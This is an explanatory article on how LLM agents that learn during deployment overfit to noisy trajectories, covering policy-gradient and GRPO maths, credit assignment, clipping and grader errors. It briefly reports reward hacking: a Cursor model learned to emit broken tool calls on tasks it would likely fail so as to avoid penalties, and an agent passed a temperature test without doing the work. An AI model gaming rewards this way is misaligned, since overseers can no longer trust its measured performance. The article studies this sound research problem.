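# Overfitting to noisy trajectories: updating an AI agent's weights during deployment compared with adapting through memory alone

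## How a deployed agent can learn from its own attempts

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by acting on an environment, such as a code repository, a database or a website, and reading the results. Developers normally stop changing the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) once they release it. Such an agent starts its hundredth task in a repository with no more information about that repository than it had at the start of its first.

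Researchers have tried two ways of letting a deployed agent learn from its own attempts. Some keep training the weights during use, mostly with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Others freeze the weights and store past attempts, or notes about them, for the model to read later. Either way, the agent learns from a few attempts at a time, which are weak evidence of what works because an agent can succeed by luck or fail after doing nearly everything right. It is unsettled which approach makes an agent less likely to learn the wrong lesson from such evidence, and published comparisons have had conflicting results.

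### The agent loop and the task stream

In a typical case, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tests a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 22 issues from xarray, a Python library for labelled data arrays. An issue is a bug report or a request for a change, and the agent has to edit the code to resolve it. At each turn, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes one block of shell commands, and receives their output. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the agent submits its edit or reaches the turn limit, here 40. A grader then runs the issue's tests and returns a reward of 1 if the edit resolves the issue and 0 if it does not, with feedback on how many of the required tests passed.

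An attempt is one run of the agent on a task (some papers call it a "rollout" or "episode"), and a trajectory is the full record of its observations, reasoning, actions and outcome. Tasks that arrive one after another, such as a series of issues in the same software library, form a task stream. Each task counts towards the agent's performance and provides experience for later ones.

Experience helps because the tasks share structure that the agent does not know in advance. In xarray, this structure includes where things are in the code and how to run the tests. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has a database task in which the hidden structure is easier to see. The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of Amazon product reviews, with at most 15 exploratory queries for each. It has to discover that a column called "vrf" marks verified reviews,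 and that prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that has learned these conventions needs far fewer queries for later questions, until a migration halfway through renames tables and reformats columns, making some of what it learned false.

### Two routes from one attempt to the next task

An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its next action or token, given what it has read. Mirtaheri and colleagues write it as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), where θ is the model's weights and c is the context, meaning all the text in the model's input. For a fixed model design, the policy depends only on θ and c, so an attempt at one xarray issue can influence the next only by changing θ or c.

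To change the weights, the system runs a training step on the finished attempts. It usually leaves the original model untouched and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to it. Mirtaheri and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. For each task, they ran eight training steps on 32 attempts, then carried the adapter and the optimizer's internal state over to the next task. The weight change takes up no room in the context, and it applies to every later task, whether or not it is relevant there.

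Updates of this sort are slow. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an agent after each playthrough of a text adventure game, and one update took five to ten minutes on four H100 graphics processors. Saving the transcript took under a second, and having a model write a reflection on it took 15 to 25 seconds.

Stored text costs money later, each time the model reads it. Space is also limited. Mirtaheri and colleagues set aside 75,776 tokens for past attempts, and once that space was full, the system had to drop the oldest attempts or stop adding new ones. Among the context and memory systems that Asawa and colleagues tested, the average cost of a run through a task sequence ranged from $7.60 to $62.80, with the highest cost for a system that keeps rewriting a playbook of lessons.

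The routes also differ in how easily an operator can undo a mistake. Deleting a bad note removes it from the context at once. Removing an adapter is just as easy, but it also removes everything the agent has learned through it. To remove the effect of only one bad attempt, the operator would have to restore the adapter from before that attempt and redo all the later training. Deleting a note may not remove all of its effects either, because attempts the agent made while reading it may still be stored.

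A change to an agent's weights or memory lasts beyond the task that caused it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this persistence to distinguish learning after deployment from ordinary extra computation. For example, sampling several answers and keeping the most common one may improve a single reply, but it leaves the system unchanged.

### Four ways a trajectory can mislead

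The most obvious source of noise is chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software issues and collected 60,000 trajectories. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the issues in an average run. Given five tries per issue, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. So on more than a third of the issues, five tries by the unchanged agent would produce both successes and failures.

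Turning off deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words does not prevent this. In two runs with that setting on a task in the Django web framework, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then the agent planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. An agent that learned from this pair might come to prefer searching directories, which may or may not be useful in general.

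The environment also adds randomness. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts, retry policies and delays among the causes of variation between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run of a task and 0.10 on its third. Mirtaheri and colleagues had to count occasional infrastructure faults as attempts with zero reward, which a learning algorithm cannot distinguish from poor work by the agent.

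A second problem is that the reward may be wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for a standard coding benchmark and found that about one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents were incorrect. Strict tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which their new tests depended on details of one reference solution that a valid alternative might not share.

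The streams of Mirtaheri and colleagues contain both errors. One database task asked for loan counts in two groups without specifying an order, and the grader rejected the correct counts because the rows weren't in the order it expected. In a simulated laboratory, an agent had to melt chocolate, measure its temperature and choose a box based on whether the result was above −10°C. In one attempt, it waited without heating anything, read 10°C, chose the correct box and passed.

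Rewards can also be missing. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Its model then learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Even when an agent succeeds by skill rather than luck, some of its steps may not have contributed. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out the clothes. A reward that arrives only at the end gives the useless trip to the bathroom as much credit as opening the cabinet. *TrajEvolve* therefore tests a step by deleting it, along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and replaying the rest. If the task still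 succeeds, the step was redundant. This test works only where the system can replay the environment. It also does not apply to steps that only gather information, because the replayed actions are fixed in advance and do not depend on what the agent observes. This is a serious gap for coding agents, because much of their work is reading files.

Failed attempts often contain good work. The unsuccessful Django run, for example, found the right file. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines agents that retry after a command fails. If the retry runs correctly but the final answer is wrong, the retry gets the same negative credit as the command that failed, and retries are more common in incorrect trajectories. When every attempt at a task fails, the final reward can't be used to separate steps that made progress from pointless ones. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision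 Models* (2026), a separate model scored individual steps in household tasks where all eight attempts had failed. Steps that reached a new place or opened or handled an object were a fifth of the total but made up nearly all of the top-scoring tenth.

### Overfitting, and how to detect it in a stream

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it fits chance details of its training data at the expense of new data. Researchers detect this by testing the model on held-out examples, but a deployed agent's stream of tasks has no held-out set. Here overfitting means fitting chance details of past attempts in a way that does not help later tasks, or harms them. An agent that once guessed the right file in xarray and now always guesses has overfitted, whether the habit is stored in an adapter or in a note. Freezing the weights does not prevent overfitting. Every system that Asawa and colleagues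 tested had frozen weights, and the agents still "frequently overfit to immediate observations".

A score-then-update protocol is designed to expose the problem. In the version of Mirtaheri and colleagues, the agent meets a new task with the weights and context it has built up from earlier ones and makes 16 attempts. The share that succeeds is its score on that task, p<sub>j</sub> for task number j. Only then may those attempts enter the memory or a training step. A second round on the same task supplies more experience but does not count. The result for a stream of N tasks is the average

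S = (1/N) Σ p<sub>j</sub>,

and the gain is ΔS = S − S<sub>base</sub>, where S<sub>base</sub> is the score of the same model on the same tasks without any learning.

The agent is therefore scored on each task before it has learned anything from that task. An accidental detail it picks up from the seventh xarray issue can raise its score only if that detail helps on the eighth or a later one. An agent that learns only useless lessons shows no gain, and harmful lessons pull the gain below zero. The absence of a gain does not prove overfitting, since an agent that learned nothing would show the same result. A clearer sign is that the agent improves on a task it has just practised but does no better on its first attempt at the next.

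Scoring an agent repeatedly on one task can hide all this. In the benchmark of He and colleagues, the agent plays the same text adventure 50 times from the same starting position, and every playthrough counts. The agent can therefore raise its score by memorising a list of commands that works only in this copy of the game. He and colleagues call the strategies their method learns a form of "strategic overfitting" and warn that these might fail if, say, a key were in a different room. This is not a problem if the user wants the same job done 50 times, but the score is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on a different job.

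Score-then-update also has weaknesses. It measures only the tasks in the stream, so an agent could lose other skills without changing S. The tasks may also be too similar to each other. In one of the streams used by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the 21 file-management tasks are three variants each of seven templates, so some of the apparent transfer there may come from the agent remembering a template.

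### Within an attempt, between attempts, across tasks

Papers on learning "at test time" mix three settings in which the same accident can have quite different effects.

An agent can update itself in the middle of an attempt, before there is a final outcome to guide the update. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) train an adapter on the agent's own text during an episode. This raised success on household tasks by up to 5.0 percentage points, but used up to 1.9 times the resources of running without training.

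An agent can instead learn between attempts at the same task, as in the text adventures. The location of a key is then worth remembering, because the key will be in the same place next time. Such a detail is usually noise when the tasks differ, as in the xarray stream.

The usual terms blur these distinctions. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) both have a category for adaptation during a task, and the second contrasts it with learning carried from one task to another. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) instead distinguishes methods that work on a single problem from methods that carry experience across completed episodes. Fifty playthroughs of one game could fit either description, because they are a single problem but also fifty completed episodes. A gain across those playthroughs is not yet evidence of a gain on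 a stream of different tasks.

### Why training before release suffers less

Developers face the same noise when they train a model before release, but they have far more data to average it out. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent attempts. If an agent's true success rate on a task is one half, the standard error of the estimate is 12.5 percentage points with 16 attempts and 1.25 with 1,600. A large batch also covers many different tasks, so the oddities of any one task have little effect. In a short stream, the whole batch may come from a single xarray issue, and all its attempts share that issue's oddities.

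Updating an agent's weights after release can take a lot of data. Cursor trains on real use, and Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from many users for each cycle. They still describe the objective as noisy and in need of large batches. They then run a set of tests on the new version before users get it. An agent working alone in one repository doesn't have that much data to train on.

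Using more attempts averages out luck but doesn't correct a faulty grader. If an issue's tests always accept a particular wrong patch, 1,600 attempts will be as misleading as 16. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing and checking tasks in advance, and SWE-ABS did check all 500 of the tasks it used. During deployment, the agent usually learns from an issue's tests before anyone has checked them.

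## How one noisy trajectory changes the weights

Most methods for training language-model agents, including GRPO, are versions of the policy gradient. This method makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. The calculation uses only the agent's actions and the reward, so a lucky success has the same effect as an earned one. Luck averages out over many attempts, but when the weights are updated from a single attempt, it affects them in full.

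### From a reward to a change in the weights

Suppose an agent with weights θ produces a trajectory τ with probability P<sub>θ</sub>(τ), and a grader gives that trajectory the reward R(τ). Training tries to raise the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> P<sub>θ</sub>(τ) R(τ).

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises J fastest. Calculating it directly would mean going through every possible trajectory. But ∇P = P ∇log P, so the gradient is also an average over the trajectories that the agent actually produces:

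∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P<sub>θ</sub>(τ)].

The probability of a trajectory is a product. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action a<sub>t</sub> in its context c<sub>t</sub> by the environment's probability of responding as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the weights. This leaves

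∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>)].

The formula therefore requires the probabilities of only the agent's own actions, not a model of the database or test suite it works with. But the environment's randomness still affects the reward, and the formula has no term that corrects for it.

One more change makes the estimate steadier. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient as it was, provided b does not depend on the actions in the attempt, because E[b ∇log P<sub>θ</sub>(τ)] = b ∇Σ<sub>τ</sub> P<sub>θ</sub>(τ) = b ∇1 = 0. The difference A = R − b is the advantage, and a good baseline is the reward the agent can expect on that task. A training step on one attempt is then

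θ ← θ + η A Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>).

Each gradient term is the direction that makes one of the agent's actions more probable in the context where the agent took it. The advantage determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The step size η scales the change. Raising the probability of one action leaves less for the others, since the probabilities add up to one.

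### A choice between two actions

A one-decision problem shows how noisy this is. Action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 40%. The agent starts by choosing each half the time, so the baseline here is its expected reward, 0.5. The only parameter is the logit difference z, the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's. It starts at 0, and raising it makes A more likely. At that starting point, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to z is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

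| Action and result | Probability | Advantage | Gradient of log-probability | Single-attempt gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 30% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| A fails | 20% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| B succeeds | 20% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| B fails | 30% | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The expected gradient is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, which correctly favours A. But each attempt gives either +0.25 or −0.25, both five times the expected size, and 40% of attempts give the wrong sign.

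With a step size of 4, the expected gradient would raise the probability of A from 50% to 55%, but one lucky success of B moves z from 0 to −1, which cuts the probability of A to 27%. This step size is deliberately large. Step sizes for language models are often a few millionths, but they aren't comparable with this one because in a language model a very large number of weights move together to change the probability of one action.

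Averaging the gradients of 16 attempts before updating helps, but the average still points the wrong way about 14% of the time, when fewer than eight attempts favour A. In another 14% of cases, the attempts split evenly and the update is zero. With 100 attempts, the chance of a wrong direction falls to about 2%.

This example uses a perfect baseline. With no baseline, failures would change nothing and each success would give a gradient of plus or minus 0.5. The average would still be 0.05, but the variance would be about twice as large. A baseline therefore removes some of the noise, but even a perfect one doesn't remove the noise due to luck in an individual attempt.

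If A and B are equally good, the expected gradient is zero, but the gradient from each trajectory still has a size of 0.25. After one update with a step size of 4, the agent chooses one of them 73% of the time, even though it is no better than the other. This does no harm while the two are equal, but the habit may matter on a later task where they are not. Many of an agent's decisions are like this, such as which of two unrelated files to open first.

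### One reward for hundreds of steps

A real attempt contains many decisions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on credit assignment, the problem of identifying which actions caused an outcome. A model usually writes between 500 and about 30,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem. Agent attempts take 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO multiplies the gradient of every token in an attempt by the same advantage.

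Suppose an attempt consists of 64 choices, each between two actions and each with its own parameter. Only one of them, the choice between A and B, affects the result. A single attempt changes all 64 parameters by the same amount. If the attempt succeeds, a step of size 4 raises the probability of each action the agent took from 50% to 73%, including the 63 that made no difference.

This method can still work because irrelevant actions occur in successes about as often as in failures, so their expected gradient is zero and their rewards and penalties cancel over enough attempts. But this takes many attempts. With 16, the averaged gradient for each irrelevant choice still has a standard deviation of 0.0625, which is larger than the expected gradient of 0.05 for the choice that matters.

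GRPO's fixed baseline adds to the problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GRPO compares every step with the average reward for attempts from the start of the task, even though the agent's chance of success changes along the way. Suppose a coding agent has a 50% chance of success at the start and a 90% chance once it has found the faulty function. If it then breaks something else and fails, GRPO gives the search that raised its chances the same negative advantage as the edit that caused the failure.

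The formula needs a separate advantage A<sub>t</sub> for each step. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that the final reward doesn't supply one, because it only records whether the task succeeded. Researchers have tried to get step-level advantages by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. GiGPO, for example, finds identical states in several attempts at a task, such as the same product page in a web shop. It compares the result that followed each action there with the average for that state, and adds this local advantage to GRPO's.

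The local comparison is also noisy, because it still depends on what happens later in the attempt. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In a shopping task, two attempts correctly clicked the "three meat" flavour on the same page. One finished the purchase in 8 steps, while the other went back to browse more pages and finished in 23. Because GiGPO discounts later rewards, the click got an advantage of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. In a household task, the agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove, and in four attempts it washed the pot, which does nothing to cool it. One of those attempts succeeded because of later actions, so washing the pot got an advantage of 4.13 in that attempt and −0.74 in the other three.

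Wang and colleagues' AdaStep method reduces the weight of the local advantage when luck explains most of the differences in results. The advantage becomes A<sub>E</sub> + w(s) A<sub>S</sub>, where A<sub>E</sub> is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, A<sub>S</sub> is the local one, and w(s) estimates how much of the variation in results at state s comes from the choice of action. The correct click then gets two positive values, 1.07 and 0.35. Washing the pot gets 0.86 in the successful attempt and −0.56 in the others. The useless action still gets credit when the attempt succeeds, but less. On three agent benchmarks, AdaStep scored up to 9.36 percentage points higher than GiGPO.

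Search agents rarely pass through exactly the same state twice, so *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) matches similar actions instead of identical states. Its agent periodically summarises its work and cites the earlier turns that held important evidence. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite similar searches, training strengthens the credit for those searches. If only failed attempts cite them, training strengthens the penalty, and if both kinds do, the citation adds no extra credit. On a test of hard search questions, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 8.5 points higher with this method than with the best other reinforcement-learning method tested, and a model with 32 billion scored 5.6 points higher.

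All of these comparisons require several attempts at the same task. From a single log, it can be impossible to tell even whether an action helps or hurts. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden condition is on half the time. The agent happens to choose action 1 when the condition is on and action 0 when it is off, and every attempt succeeds. This log would result if action 1 always works and action 0 works only when the condition is off, which would make action 1 the better choice overall. The same log would result if action 0 always works and action 1 works only when the condition is on, which would make action 0 better.

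A system can test which of two actions is better by restoring the state before the step, trying each action repeatedly and comparing the average rewards. This is practical in a simulator or a copy of a repository, but much harder once the agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

### Comparing attempts within a group

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of attempts at one task. For G attempts with rewards r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of attempt i is

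A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions for every training step. This removes the need for a second network to predict rewards, which would typically be as large as the model itself.

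Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results a large weight. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it gets 2.65 and the failures get −0.38 each. On a task the agent usually fails, a single success may well be a fluke, as when an agent passed the chocolate test without heating anything. On an easy task, if seven attempts succeed and a server fault stops the eighth, every action in the eighth attempt gets −2.65, however sensible it was.

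*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, for a simplified version of GRPO without clipping, that the group as a whole still produces the largest gradient when the success rate is 50%. GRPO therefore changes the weights most on tasks where the agent's results are least predictable. That unpredictability comes partly from real differences between the agent's strategies and partly from luck.

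When all attempts in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero. Standard implementations set the advantages to zero because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no influence on the update, leaving only a penalty on distance from a reference model, if the training uses one. The agent learns nothing from eight failures, even if some came much closer to succeeding than others. It also learns nothing from eight successes, so a grader that accepts every attempt at least doesn't reinforce any of them.

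Groups in which every attempt has the same result are common. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G has identical results with probability p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 43% when p is 0.9. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) collected 100 groups of eight attempts at household tasks. All eight attempts failed in 25 groups and succeeded in 14. The share of identical groups can also grow as training makes the agent more consistent, as *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports for agents that operate phone apps.

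Groups without a signal also shrink the update from the rest of the batch. The update averages over all attempts, so attempts with zero advantage add nothing to the sum but still count in the divisor. If 40% of the attempts have zero advantage, the gradient is 40% smaller than it would be without them. Zhai and Wang stopped a group after ten steps if its attempts had taken nearly the same actions, and left it out of training. This cut the share of zero-advantage attempts from about 40% to 28%, made the gradient 16% larger, and shortened training by 10.7%. Success on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 points.

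Another remedy, dynamic sampling, has the agent repeat the task until the group contains both a success and a failure. If the success rate is p, the expected number of attempts is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, or about 10 when p is 10% and about 100 when p is 1%. A developer may accept that many attempts before release, but a user waiting for one bug fix probably won't.

### When a live task comes only once

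In many deployments the agent gets one attempt at each task. The average reward of a group of one equals its only reward, so GRPO's advantage is always zero and the agent learns nothing.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replace the group with a running estimate of the success rate on each task. They represent the estimate by two numbers, α for successes and β for failures, both of which shrink as older results become less relevant. After an attempt with reward r, which is 1 or 0, the update is

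α ← ρα + r, β ← ρβ + (1 − r), v = α/(α + β),

and the advantage is A = r − v<sub>old</sub>, where v<sub>old</sub> is the estimate from before the attempt. Using the old estimate keeps the baseline independent of what the agent has just done, as the derivation requires. The factor ρ lies between 0.875 and 0.96, and it falls when the policy has changed a lot since the last attempt at the task, because old results then predict new ones less well.

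For example, if α and β are both 4, the estimate is 0.5 and a success has an advantage of 0.5. With ρ at 0.875, that success changes α to 4.5 and β to 3.5, which raises the estimate to 0.5625. A second success would then have an advantage of 0.4375, so successes change the weights less as they become more expected.

Xu and Ding compared this with GRPO by training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. During the GRPO run, the share of attempts in groups without a signal rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. On five competitions, the most common of 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time with the running estimate and 60.4% with GRPO. Individual answers showed little difference, with 56.0% correct using the running estimate and 55.7% using GRPO. The running estimate nearly halved the variance of the training signal compared with raw rewards, and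 performance dropped sharply without it.

These results don't carry over directly to an agent working through a stream of new tasks. The method makes one attempt per task in each training step, but it returns to the same tasks later, and it starts from eight attempts at each task. Training without those initial attempts was unstable at first and ended with a lower score. An issue that a user has just reported has no past results to start from. Xu and Ding also didn't train agents on long tasks, and the 4.35× speed-up they report for such agents comes from a simulation of waiting times.

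A system could instead use the agent's average success on earlier tasks as the baseline. The gradient would still be right on average, but a poor baseline makes it noisier. If the agent has solved 40% of its tasks so far and then solves one that it would solve on every try, its success has an advantage of 0.6, and the update makes everything it did more probable, including accidental actions. In GRPO, every attempt in the group would have succeeded, so each would have had an advantage of zero and the weights would not have changed.

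A single update can be wrong even when the baseline is estimated perfectly. In the choice between A and B, the baseline was exactly right, and 40% of updates still went the wrong way. Xu and Ding deal with this by averaging over 2,048 different problems in each training step, which an agent with a single user would take a long time to collect.

### Why a fixed step size leaves the weights jittering

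At the best weights, the average gradient is zero, but the gradient from a single attempt usually isn't. An update there therefore usually moves the weights away, and the average gradient pulls them back only after they have moved. With a fixed step size, the weights keep wandering around the best point. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) shows more generally that training quickly gets close to a good solution, and then noise prevents further progress. A common remedy is to halve the step size whenever progress stalls. In the paper's analysis, each halving requires training for twice as long at the new size.

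The choice between A and B is an exception. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that on this kind of problem, the basic policy gradient eventually settles on the better action with any constant step size. It does so because the updates shrink as the policy becomes certain. When the agent chooses an action with probability p, the gradient of that action's log-probability is 1 − p, so a policy that chooses A 99% of the time barely changes after another success with A. These shrinking updates keep the policy from becoming certain of the worse action so quickly that it stops trying the better one.

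The guarantee covers only a single decision repeated forever, with a separate parameter for each action and no two actions equally good. It also concerns only the eventual result, which can take a long time to reach, whereas a deployed agent soon moves on to other tasks. It does not cover more aggressive methods such as natural policy gradients, which can commit permanently to the worse action after a few lucky results.

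Jitter also returns whenever something keeps the policy from becoming certain. In a language model, this can happen because many decisions share one set of weights and can pull it in different directions. A penalty for moving away from an earlier policy has a similar effect. Suppose training on A and B subtracts 0.2 times a measure of the distance from the original 50/50 policy. The best compromise is then to choose A 73% of the time. From there, one lucky success of B lowers the probability of A to 35% with a step size of 4, but only to 70% with a step size of 0.4.

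### What it costs to limit a single attempt

Averaging over more attempts is the most direct protection against noise, but halving the random error takes four times as many attempts. In deployment, the agent must either repeat tasks or wait for enough of them to come in, and it gains nothing from its experience in the meantime.

A smaller step size reduces the effect of a noisy attempt without requiring extra attempts. With a step size of 0.25 instead of 4, a lucky success of B lowers the probability of A only from 50% to 48%. Sixteen single-attempt updates of this size move the weights about as far as one update of size 4 on the average of 16 attempts, so small steps average over time. But the agent also learns useful lessons 16 times more slowly. If it followed the average gradient, it would need about 87 attempts to raise the probability of A from 50% to 73%.

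A stream of 22 tasks, the length of the xarray stream, would end long before that. With one attempt per task, the agent would choose A about 57% of the time at the end of an average run. In more than a tenth of runs, it would still choose B more often than A. A step size small enough to be safe can therefore leave an agent having learned little by the end of a short stream, while a step size large enough for it to learn quickly also lets a single accidental result change its behavior.

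Clipping addresses a different danger, which is training several times on the same attempts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on one trajectory often cause "destructively large policy updates". Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio ρ<sub>t</sub> between an action's new and old probability, and maximises

min(ρ<sub>t</sub>A, clip(ρ<sub>t</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

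With ε at 0.2, the update stops raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by more than 20%, and stops lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage once it has fallen by more than 20%.

Suppose the agent takes ten training steps of size 0.4 on one lucky success of B. Without clipping, the probability of A falls from 50% to 28%. With clipping, B's ratio passes the limit after the fifth step, and training stops with A at 38%. Clipping doesn't affect the first step, because the ratio is then exactly 1, inside the allowed range. A single step of size 4 would therefore still cut A to 27%, so containing a noisy attempt with clipping also requires a small step size.

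On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Training without any limit scored −0.39, because on one task it ended up far worse than random. Clipping scored 0.82 with ε at 0.2, compared with 0.76 at a tighter limit of 0.1 and 0.70 at a looser limit of 0.3. Guo and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in language models, where a low limit removes the gradient for many tokens and makes the model worse, while a high one can make training unstable. They set ε to 10 in one stage of training, which hardly restricts increases.

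A distance penalty applies to the whole policy instead of to single actions. It subtracts β D<sub>KL</sub> from the objective, where the KL divergence D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and β sets the penalty's strength. Schulman and colleagues penalized distance from the policy before the update, doubling β when the policy had moved much further than intended and halving it when it had moved much less. The best version scored 0.74, lower than clipping. The distance starts at zero and grows very slowly at first, so this penalty also barely changes the first step.

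GRPO usually measures the distance from a reference model instead. Over hundreds of updates, an agent can drift a long way even if each update stays close to the policy before it, whereas a fixed reference limits the total drift. But the penalty holds back good lessons as much as bad ones, as with the agent that could choose A only 73% of the time. When a group has no signal, only the penalty remains in the update, and it moves the weights back towards the reference. Guo and colleagues used a weak penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model move further over time.

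Some methods try to get more out of each batch without letting it move the weights too far. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization*, take several training steps on the same attempts, move the weights part of the way back towards where they started, and then take one more step. On mathematics problems, this matched GRPO's best accuracy with up to 4.93 times fewer attempts. They argue that the inner steps dampen noise in the direction of the update. That may be so for a batch of 256 questions with eight answers each, but more steps on the same attempts add no new evidence about whether a success was luck. If the batch is one lucky success of B, every inner step pushes the weights towards B. Moving part of the way back reduces both the error and whatever the agent has correctly learned.

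## When the reward itself is wrong

In the choice between actions A and B, the grader was always right and the only noise was luck. Graders can also make mistakes. Random mistakes average out over more attempts, but systematic ones remain, and more training can teach the agent to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers with probability f<sub>+</sub> and rejects correct ones with probability f<sub>−</sub>. If these errors are random, the expected reward is

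f<sub>+</sub> + (1 − f<sub>+</sub> − f<sub>−</sub>) r,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting a baseline removes the first term, so the errors simply multiply the average gradient by 1 − f<sub>+</sub> − f<sub>−</sub>. As long as this factor is positive, the average update still points the right way.

With a perfect grader, the expected gradient in the A and B example was 0.05 in favour of A. If the grader gets 30% of rewards wrong at random, the gradient is multiplied by 0.4 and falls to 0.02. The agent then needs about six times as many attempts to find the right direction equally reliably. If the grader makes the same number of mistakes but all of them come from accepting every failure of B, then B appears to succeed every time. The expected gradient becomes −0.1, which favours B, so more attempts make the agent more likely to learn the wrong action.

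In experiments, random reward errors mostly slow learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) randomly flipped unit test results while training a small model to write Python. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model solved 20.8% of problems after training with correct rewards. With a factor of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6% when most accepted wrong ones. In another study they review, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with rewards inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were inverted for 30% of questions, so some models tolerate much less noise than the formula suggests.

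The titles of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi attribute the optimistic results to random flips and the pessimistic ones to wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes. Such labels lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of them were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Random flips are probably also easier to handle than the errors that occur in practice, since *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that when the grader is a language model, its errors are "neither uniform nor independent".

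### Learning from a majority vote

Errors in the reward are most likely to match the model's mistakes when the model supplies its own reward. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on questions without known answers. The model writes many solutions to each question, often 32 or 64, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions that end in this answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. A GRPO step then updates the weights, and the updated model writes new solutions for the next round.

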